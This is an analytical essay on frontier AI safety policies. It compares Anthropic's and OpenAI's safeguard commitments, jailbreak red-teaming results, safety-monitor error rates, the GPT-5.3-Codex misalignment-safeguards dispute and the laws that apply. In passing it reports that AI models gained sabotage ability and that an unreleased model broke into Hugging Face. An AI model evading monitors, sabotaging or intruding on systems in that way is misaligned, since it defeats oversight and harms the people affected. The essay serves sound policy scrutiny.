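The clearest breaches are of promises to have a safeguard in place and promises about timing. None of the five policies settles whether Norland may accept a weaker classifier in exchange for better monitoring, though a company that runs several safeguards will often face that choice. Under the two newest policies, an outsider could most easily prove a breach if Norland skipped a step, such as reviewing its safeguards or reporting that it had switched them off.

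A breach of version 1.0 can be less dangerous than a change that is left to judgment. Norland would breach version 1.0 even if none of its forty customers had any interest in biology. The loosened classifier is left to judgment, though a skilled attacker might do more harm with it.

### The classifier tests of 2025

Some real jailbreaks have taken about as long to find as Norland's. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it ran two large tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. Both appear in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the public version of its internal case for the new protections.

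In the earlier test, Anthropic invited 405 red-teamers to attack a model guarded by an early version of the classifiers. Those who took part spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the target questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

Anthropic then ran a public challenge in which people tried to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. A grader gave them feedback on each answer. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and their average was 50. After answering seven questions, they spent at least three more hours of active work on the last one. This helps explain why nobody succeeded in the earlier test, where few people can have worked for close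 to 33 hours.

The jailbreaks also seemed to make the model less useful. Anthropic scored each answer by how many of the expected technical details it contained. Averaged over the eight questions, successful jailbreaks scored about 4.8 points and an unguarded model about 7.0, though on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher. Anthropic said the gap was probably due largely to people moving on once they had a passing score, so it does not show how much a patient attacker could have extracted.

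The earlier test comes close to satisfying the "fail to elicit" wording of version 1.0. Its testers worked far longer than the many dozens of hours Anthropic had expected per topic, and none found a jailbreak that met the test's standard. But that standard required a lot of detail, and a jailbreak that extracted less might still have significantly enabled a catastrophe. The public challenge would have been a failure under version 1.0 if the eight answers were useful enough to do the same, because four people got all of them.

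Under version 2.0, Anthropic could argue that attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, because only about 1 percent of the 339 succeeded. This argument is strong for people who have to find their own jailbreak but weak for people who can copy someone else's, and Anthropic considered a publicly available jailbreak the most important threat.

OpenAI's version 2 lists how well red-teamers succeed with given resources as one possible measure of a safeguard. A minimum of 33 hours is such a measure, but OpenAI's published text gives no number to compare it with. Anthropic's classifier promise in version 3.0 refers to the classifiers it first deployed, so the tests also cannot show whether Anthropic has kept it.

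The production classifiers differed from the ones in the tests. They were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be less robust. According to the activation report, they also initially covered only biological weapons, whereas the public challenge had been about chemical ones. An expert in nerve agents testing Claude Opus 4 would have faced the model's training to refuse, but not the new classifiers. Version 1.0 required red-teaming of the deployment itself and included chemical weapons, so neither test could have met that requirement.

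Anthropic tested versions close to release, using its own staff, outside partners and a bug bounty. They found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had effective remedies for all of them. Version 1.0 of its policy would have required it to apply the remedies and then have the experts fail, while version 2.0 allowed it to count the remedies as part of its case.

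### How Anthropic read its own standard

Versions 2.0 and 2.2 required safeguards that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models. In May 2025, when the company had to apply this requirement to a finished product, it concluded that it had to identify the most likely ways its models could help someone obtain and use these weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It thought a precise target was not feasible, because nobody could estimate the risk from real-world statistics.

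Anthropic admitted that the policy could reasonably be read as requiring it to guard against every path to harm, or as requiring safeguards that work every time. It rejected both readings as out of proportion to their benefits, and pointed out that the policy's rules on monitoring and quick fixes were based on the assumption that some attacks would succeed.

That addresses the most extreme readings but not a more moderate one. The red-teaming criterion required attackers to be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, and a significant obstacle can still leave them with a fair chance. The moderate reading also judges a safeguard by comparison with what came before. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, so a system that withstood attack for 33 hours was a large improvement, even though a determined group could spend that long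 on it.

Anthropic chose the stricter reading of another phrase in that criterion, "relative to other available tools". In the safeguards report, it measured added harm against the tools attackers had in 2023, so a leak would count as added harm even if a newer rival offered the same help.

The case depended on how attackers would use the model. Anthropic expected people without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, as they ran into problems and came back for advice. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks that preserve most of the model's ability, and wrote in its announcement that the measures were not meant to stop other kinds. It recognized that someone might get a plan quickly and carry it out alone, but thought this less likely. It said that its protection against such threats was weaker and left them out of its main analysis.

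Norland's result under version 2.0 depends on the same assumption. If attackers need continuing help, a patch on the fifth day cuts them off. If they need only one good plan, the patch comes too late, and how long it takes to find a jailbreak matters more than how quickly it is patched.

Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks by adjusting its classifiers, often within one to ten days. If an attack revealed a fundamental weakness, Anthropic might need weeks or months to develop a new defense. Adjustments that quick would meet version 1.0's 30-day deadline in Norland's case, but a new defense might not. If misuse took only three weeks, the deadline would be ten and a half days, leaving little margin even for an adjustment.

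Anthropic's bug bounty offered $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks so that the company would learn of them before attackers could use them. For a jailbreak that took a skilled person 50 hours, the top reward would be $520 an hour. That is good pay for someone who wants money, but a terrorist has no reason to report a jailbreak for it. The company also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for unreported jailbreaks.

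Anthropic let some customers use its models without the classifiers' restrictions after checking that they were legitimate organizations, had basic security and had followed its rules. It kept monitoring them and could switch the restrictions back on. This is much more than Norland did for its forty customers. But Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its blocking classifiers had also been off on the platforms its contractors used, starting in the month of the activation report. Red-teaming a classifier, even for thousands of hours, does not show whether it is running on every platform.

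### Ten hours at the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), published with a coding model, reports a test of the company's safeguards against hacking by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute found a universal jailbreak after about 10 hours of manual work. OpenAI had given it a model with the Safety Reasoner switched on. This monitor classifies requests and answers and can block dangerous ones. The jailbreak succeeded on 77.8 percent of a set of forbidden hacking tasks, with up to 200 tries at each task.

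OpenAI's own red-teamers were slower. They spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and made 21 submissions. Six worked on all six test prompts, and another 14 worked on at least four. They averaged about 229 hours for each complete jailbreak, more than twenty times as long as the institute took. OpenAI observed that more skilled groups succeeded sooner and some less skilled ones never did, so the average is of little use for estimating how quickly the most skilled attackers, who matter most, would succeed.

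| Test | What the testers attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invited red-teamers | A model with early classifiers | More than 3,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak close to an unguarded model's detail |
| Anthropic's public challenge | A model with classifiers for chemical weapons | At least 33 hours for each success | Four people answered all eight questions |
| OpenAI's red-teamers | Earlier models with the Safety Reasoner | 1,375 hours in total | Six complete universal jailbreaks, 14 partial |
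| UK AI Security Institute | A model with the Safety Reasoner | About 10 hours | One universal jailbreak, successful on 77.8% of tasks within 200 tries |

The hours do not show that Anthropic's safeguards were better than OpenAI's, because the testers had different skills, attacked different systems and had to meet different standards of success. Hacking is also harder to police than weapons questions, because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. In 2026 Anthropic noted that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so a "universal" jailbreak can be anything from a nuisance to a serious danger.

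The number of tries also matters because each one gives OpenAI a chance to notice the account. If every task were equally hard and each try independent, a 77.8 percent chance of success within 200 tries would mean a less than 1 percent chance on each try, and an attacker would typically need more than 90 tries per task. But attacks may have succeeded right away on some tasks and never on others.

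OpenAI relied on noticing such accounts, but its monitor made many mistakes. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 77.8 percent of the user prompts and 88.8 percent of the model's answers that it should have flagged. About three-quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms, and OpenAI listed the time staff would spend on false alarms among the remaining risks. In a separate 2,151-hour exercise, red-teamers submitted 279 reports, and experts confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor should have blocked something but did not.

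OpenAI knew about the six complete jailbreaks when it released the model. It judged them "not blocking" and decided to fix them afterwards, because the Safety Reasoner was only one of several layers. Its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimized the risk. This goes further than Norland's case, in which the testers found the jailbreak only after launch.

Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, cybersecurity was one of the subjects its experts had to cover, so if the six universal jailbreaks gave significant help with a catastrophe, they would have stopped the release until the company fixed them. Version 2.0 would have required Anthropic to test and assess the model's hacking ability, but not to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard because of it. Version 3.0 has no capability threshold for cyberattacks either. Under OpenAI's trial framework, the company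 would have had to rescore the model with the jailbreaks in use.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

After the same release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, publicly accused OpenAI of not putting in place the protections against misalignment that its framework called for. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued this also broke state law, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

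GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations and OpenAI could no longer rule out the High level. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of such models for five months, but it reviewed actions only after they had happened. It wrote that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

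So the two sides did not disagree much about whether the safeguard was good enough. They disagreed about whether OpenAI needed one. Three passages in the framework bear on this:

- The list of safeguards for High cybersecurity models includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". It gives no other condition.
- The description of the risk, in the next column of the same table, warns that a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.
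- A separate table on areas of research has a row for long-range autonomy. It calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the phrase "in conjunction with" was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

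The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because the model's less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the criteria that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, reports that Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also concluded that the text was clear.

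The wording favors the critics. OpenAI's reading has some support, because the risk column describes the danger in terms of autonomy, and the company may well have had autonomy in mind. But the requirement itself is in another column, without the condition that the model be autonomous. The autonomy row of the research table already calls for a misalignment report for High models, so the cybersecurity requirement would add very little if it also applied only to autonomous models.

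An appendix to the framework makes OpenAI's reading even harder to defend. It lists claims a company can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and one of them is that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the requirement applied and tried to meet it with the same argument, but it would then have had to show that the model lacked autonomy. Under OpenAI's reading, safeguards are required only if the model can act autonomously, so the company can go ahead as long as nobody has shown that it can.

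OpenAI would have found the claim hard to establish. It acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Other results in the system card are mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI thought its own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.

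Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted deceptively but was much better at sabotage than earlier models. It added that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested mainly on this.

OpenAI could not tell whether the model had High capability in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model did and added safeguards against misuse. Although it could not reliably measure long-range autonomy either, it concluded that the model had not shown that ability and that the extra safeguards were unnecessary.

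The Midas Project's case also has a gap, because the disputed rule covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, and releasing the model to the public would not by itself have breached it. The system card refers to monitoring of "all internal Codex usage" but gives no figure for how widely staff used this model, and the framework does not define "large-scale". OpenAI did not rely on this point in its published reply.

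Nobody with authority over OpenAI has publicly settled the question. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The question mattered more by then because OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face.

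OpenAI promised in the system card to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. Until then, the disputed wording remains in force.

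## The arguments for and against open-ended tests

A more exact rule could have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics read the same phrase differently. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all moved from stated results, scores or targets toward tests that a company passes by making an argument or reaching a judgment. Whether this was a mistake depends on how much a developer can know in advance and on who judges.

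### The case for flexible wording

Nobody knows in advance which tests and safeguards will matter. In *The current state of RSPs*, a late-2024 overview of the policies, Stein-Perlman observed that even when people agree on which abilities are dangerous, they struggle to design good tests for them ahead of time and to work out which safety practices would be enough. In *From Principles to Rules*, a study of how governments might regulate the most advanced AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) described wide disagreement among experts about which safeguards suit which abilities, and called model testing "more art than science".

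In 2023, Anthropic had little basis for choosing a number of red-teaming hours for its test. If it had chosen 20, the system in its 2025 public challenge would have passed despite having universal jailbreaks, because each one took at least 33 hours to find.

A wrong guess can also do harm, because staff spend their time on the wrong measure. Suppose Norland promises to delete every paper on nerve agents from its training data. A year later, its researchers find that the model can derive the chemistry from ordinary textbooks, and that a classifier would stop far more attacks. Norland then has to choose between keeping its promise and moving the same engineers to the classifier. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can lead to a "box-ticking attitude" and give companies less reason to invent better safeguards, since they would have to use the prescribed ones anyway.

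Requiring a demanding argument avoids both problems. Norland would have to explain why nobody is likely to get the recipe by any route, including a newly discovered one. If it could not, it would have to keep the model off the market, even if it had completed every item on an old list.

Uncertainty about the future is a stronger argument against requiring specific measures than against requiring specific results. Deleting papers is a measure, whereas "experts try and fail" is a result that leaves a company free to choose its measures. This uncertainty justifies waiting to choose a pass mark, but only until testing begins.

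### What the early commitments achieved

Holden Karnofsky, who GovAI says led the development of version 3.0, helped METR devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. He wanted the policies to make companies build safeguards urgently, to test practices that governments could later require, and to help people agree about the risks. He did not count on them to lead to a long voluntary pause.

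Karnofsky considers the ASL-3 standard for jailbreaks a partial success. He thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so robust on the most dangerous subjects without a policy very similar to its own. Researchers prioritized the Constitutional Classifiers largely because of Anthropic's policy.

The policy also helped with duller work. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and with partner companies that had to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is still unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

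Writing the Safeguards Report had a useful side effect. When someone proposed changing a classifier or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

The security standard had more mixed effects. Anthropic expanded its security work, but Karnofsky worries that the focus on model weights drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought even skilled employees with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought it did not require protection against sophisticated insiders, and he believes Anthropic probably meets this less ambitious standard even without its limits on outgoing data.

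People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at the next thresholds. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development or slowing it drastically. The goals were so daunting and abstract that the work lost its urgency. He also felt enormous pressure to find that models were still below the thresholds, because finding otherwise could have forced Anthropic to stop. He does not believe the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He now favors ambitious but achievable goals.

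Karnofsky's account only partly supports the current policy. Anthropic finished its jailbreak protections under version 2.0, so an open-ended test can drive work. But under that version, a model that needed the protections and lacked them could not go on general sale. Version 3.0 kept the test's flexibility but removed this restriction. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to provide much of the same motivation, though he admits this is an open question. He is also assessing a policy that he helped to shape and then rewrite, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without a policy.

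### The company as its own judge

The main argument against open-ended tests is that the people applying them face the same pressure Karnofsky felt. The executives who decide whether safeguards are adequate are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers tend to spend too little on safety because much of the harm would fall on other people. GovAI writes that until outside reviewers play a larger part, Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty for an unwelcome finding. Anthropic could instead have given the decision to someone with nothing to lose from such a finding.

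Outsiders also have trouble telling when a company has failed an open-ended test, which weakens the company's incentive to pass it. Suppose fixing a safeguard would delay Norland's release at a cost of $20 million, while a public scandal over a broken promise would cost $100 million. If outsiders have a 60 percent chance of noticing the breach, releasing the model without the fix has an expected cost of $60 million, so Norland fixes the safeguard. If the test is so vague that the chance is only 5 percent, the expected cost is $5 million, and a company that cares only about money releases the model without the fix.

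A failure also attracts less attention if nothing happens afterwards. GovAI thinks pausing would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously. It does not expect the same reaction to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptably high but justifies going ahead.

### The LeCun test

An open-ended test constrains careful developers far more than careless ones. The LeCun test, which Stein-Perlman cited against version 2.0, checks for this weakness. It comes from *The Checklist* (2024), an essay by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published six weeks before that version took effect. The test is to imagine that another developer adopts a copy of the policy as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least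 "fail in a very visible and accountable way".

The policy can fail even if the person in charge is honest. Suppose Norland's new head of safety believes that no chatbot could help anyone make a nerve agent. Under OpenAI's current test, this person could honestly conclude that the risk is sufficiently minimized, because they thought it was tiny from the start.

Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, the head of safety would have more to do, including mapping threats, arranging red-teaming and writing a report, but could still interpret every ambiguous result as reassuring. Version 1.0 would leave less room for interpretation, because other specialists could read the transcript of any successful attack.

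None of these policies passes the LeCun test. Stein-Perlman wrote that nobody knew how to write a policy that would pass without being extremely conservative. Norland could pass by promising never to release a model that knows any chemistry, but its models could not then help chemistry students. The test is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for rejecting them, because it shows how much each one depends on the goodwill of the people applying it.

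In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman came to accept flexible commitments, provided that strong versions had external auditing. This condition answers much of his original complaint, because an auditor with access to the safeguards can find that they do not work even if the head of safety thinks the whole exercise is pointless.

The audit has to examine the safeguards themselves, though. Stein-Perlman wanted auditors to look at dangerous capabilities and security, and noted that a check of procedures would not solve the underlying problem. When he wrote his overview, developers sometimes let outside evaluators test a model before release, but most evaluators lacked deep enough access or advance permission to publish their findings, and some ran out of time. Outsiders have since had better access in some cases, including METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports and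 the four firms that attacked Astra's safeguards. They can inform or embarrass a company with their findings, but they cannot stop a release.

Karnofsky does not think a policy should aim to pass the LeCun test. He argues that nobody understands the risks well enough to write rules that would work at a company where no one cares about safety. He expects most of the benefit to come from employees who do care. Outsiders can then, in his view, compare what companies publish and press those that are behind to catch up. They can do this only if those companies publish something comparable. xAI did not disclose the "safety thresholds" it applied to Grok 4.6, so outsiders have very little to compare.

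### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge or other official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of water pollution. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard might ban the release of hazardous substances and leave a court to decide later whether a particular chemical was hazardous.

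By this definition, the red-teaming condition in Anthropic's version 1.0 was closer to a rule, and OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is almost a pure standard. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter. For example, the seven criteria in Anthropic's version 2.0 were quite detailed but still left the main decision for later.

What people know in advance also matters more than the wording. If everyone expects the court to rely on a particular government study, the general ban works almost like a list. OpenAI could likewise keep the wording of its test and make it work much more like a rule by publishing its efficacy thresholds before testing begins.

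Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. In a hypothetical example, a rule takes 100 hours to write and one hour to apply each time, while a standard takes ten hours to write and ten to apply each time. The totals are equal after ten uses, and beyond that the rule takes less time. But if the technology changes so quickly that the rule is obsolete after five uses, the standard takes less time, at 60 hours compared with 105. Frontier AI resembles the second situation, since each company makes only a few major releases a year and the dangers change between them.

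Kaplow also considers systems in which people report on their own conduct. These tend to be efficient when people can learn the facts much more easily than the government can, as AI developers clearly can. But when requirements become more detailed, some people will gather information only to work out how best to report their conduct, not to improve it.

Schuett and colleagues apply the distinction to frontier AI, using the term "principles" instead of "standards". They recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Governments could require developers to have a safety policy and could specify what it should cover, without dictating the capability thresholds or the tests. One reason the researchers give is that judging whether a company's practices are adequate is much easier than specifying those practices in advance.

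Schuett and colleagues attach two conditions: regulators and third parties would have to watch closely how developers applied the principles, and governments would urgently have to build the expertise to do so. Regulators would need access to information and the power to correct bad practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Schuett and colleagues are less sure what follows from developers' poor incentives, because a company that would interpret a principle selfishly might also look for gaps in a rule.

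Developers have adopted the flexible requirements in this proposal, but mostly without the close oversight. Schuett and colleagues predicted that requirements would probably become more like rules as good practices emerged, but developers have moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's test was a stated red-teaming result in 2023 and a finding in its own Risk Report in 2026. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving serious training alerts is an exception.

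### What standards need in order to work

A driver's legal duty to take reasonable care is about as vague as a duty to minimize risk sufficiently, but it still has force because a court can apply it. The table compares an ordinary negligence case with the developers' voluntary policies.

| Condition | Negligence case | Voluntary safety policies |
|---|---|---|
| A judge with no stake in the result | A court | The company's own executives |
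| Someone who can demand a ruling | The injured person | No outsider, though Anthropic's Trust can request a review |
| Access to the evidence | Each side can demand documents from the other | The company decides what most outsiders see |
| Earlier decisions that guide later ones | Published judgments | Some published reports, which the company need not follow |
| A penalty for failure | Damages | Mostly damage to the company's reputation |

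An independent judge is the most important of these, and companies could do more to provide one. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggested appointing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer for a single three-year term that nobody could renew or cut short. The officer could then reject a release without fear of losing the job. Anthropic has argued that no well-established organizations exist to carry out broader reviews. GovAI replies that the company could help create them by committing to work with them, which would show demand.

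Precedent is only slightly better developed. Once a court has ruled that a solvent is hazardous, the next factory owner knows not to release it, and the standard gradually becomes more like a rule. In May 2025, Anthropic similarly decided that robust safeguards meant putting "significant obstacles" in an attacker's way. It could have applied that reading to later models and refined it with each decision, but it replaced the standard nine months later.

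OpenAI's decision to release Astra is harder to use as a precedent because OpenAI published the test results but not the level of risk it accepted. If a later model did worse on the same tests, outsiders could say that its safeguards were weaker but not that they were inadequate.

### What the law adds

Paul Christiano, who did much to develop this kind of policy at METR, warned in 2023 that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. His *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that even early policies reduced risk by creating urgency around important protections. A law can go further by having someone other than the developer judge compliance, but only if it sets a safeguard requirement for them to judge.

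California's SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. GovAI notes that the law also calls for quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but the law sets no level they must reach. The attorney general could act if Norland skipped a review it had promised or misled the public about its risks, but weak safeguards alone would not be a breach if Norland had followed its framework.

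This gives developers a reason to avoid exact promises. A single transcript could prove a violation if Norland's framework requires experts to fail for 50 hours. If it requires only that executives find the risk acceptable, the state would have to show that they never really made that finding. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law because OpenAI had listed a particular safeguard for a particular kind of model.

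Developers have also begun writing separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and that the newer document applies the "relevant parts" to particular regulations. If a court treated only the newer document as the framework the law requires, breaking a promise in the older one might no longer be illegal.

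New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks from January 1, 2027, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its framework could discover that Norland's classifier was switched off for forty customers, but would have no reason to check whether the classifier worked well. How much the audits add will therefore depend on whether auditors also assess how well the safeguards work.

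European Union law gives developers the clearest duty to achieve a result. As Schuett and colleagues explain, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, regardless of their own policies. The EU's code of practice sets out how they can do so. Under the code, a developer still proposes which risks are acceptable, but must justify its decision in a report to the European Commission's AI Office.

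The Commission does not have to accept the justification. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of their global turnover. It can also demand stronger safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk.

| Law | If Norland breaks its own framework | If Norland follows its framework but has weak safeguards |
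|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state can seek a penalty | No breach for that reason alone |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The state can seek a fine | No breach for that reason alone |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An auditor can report it | Auditors might criticize the safeguards if their work extends that far |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Commission can investigate | The Commission can find the safeguards inadequate and demand better ones |

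Of the four, only the EU's system clearly allows an outsider to overrule a company's judgment about its own safeguards. The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so it has had little time to set precedents. It will also need enough experts to challenge a long technical argument from the people who built the model.

American courts could judge safeguards too, under ordinary negligence law. Schuett and colleagues list this kind of liability as one way to enforce safety requirements after the fact. A jury could find that Norland had been careless even if it had kept every promise in its framework. But someone would usually have to suffer harm first, and no company could fully compensate the victims of an attack that killed thousands of people.
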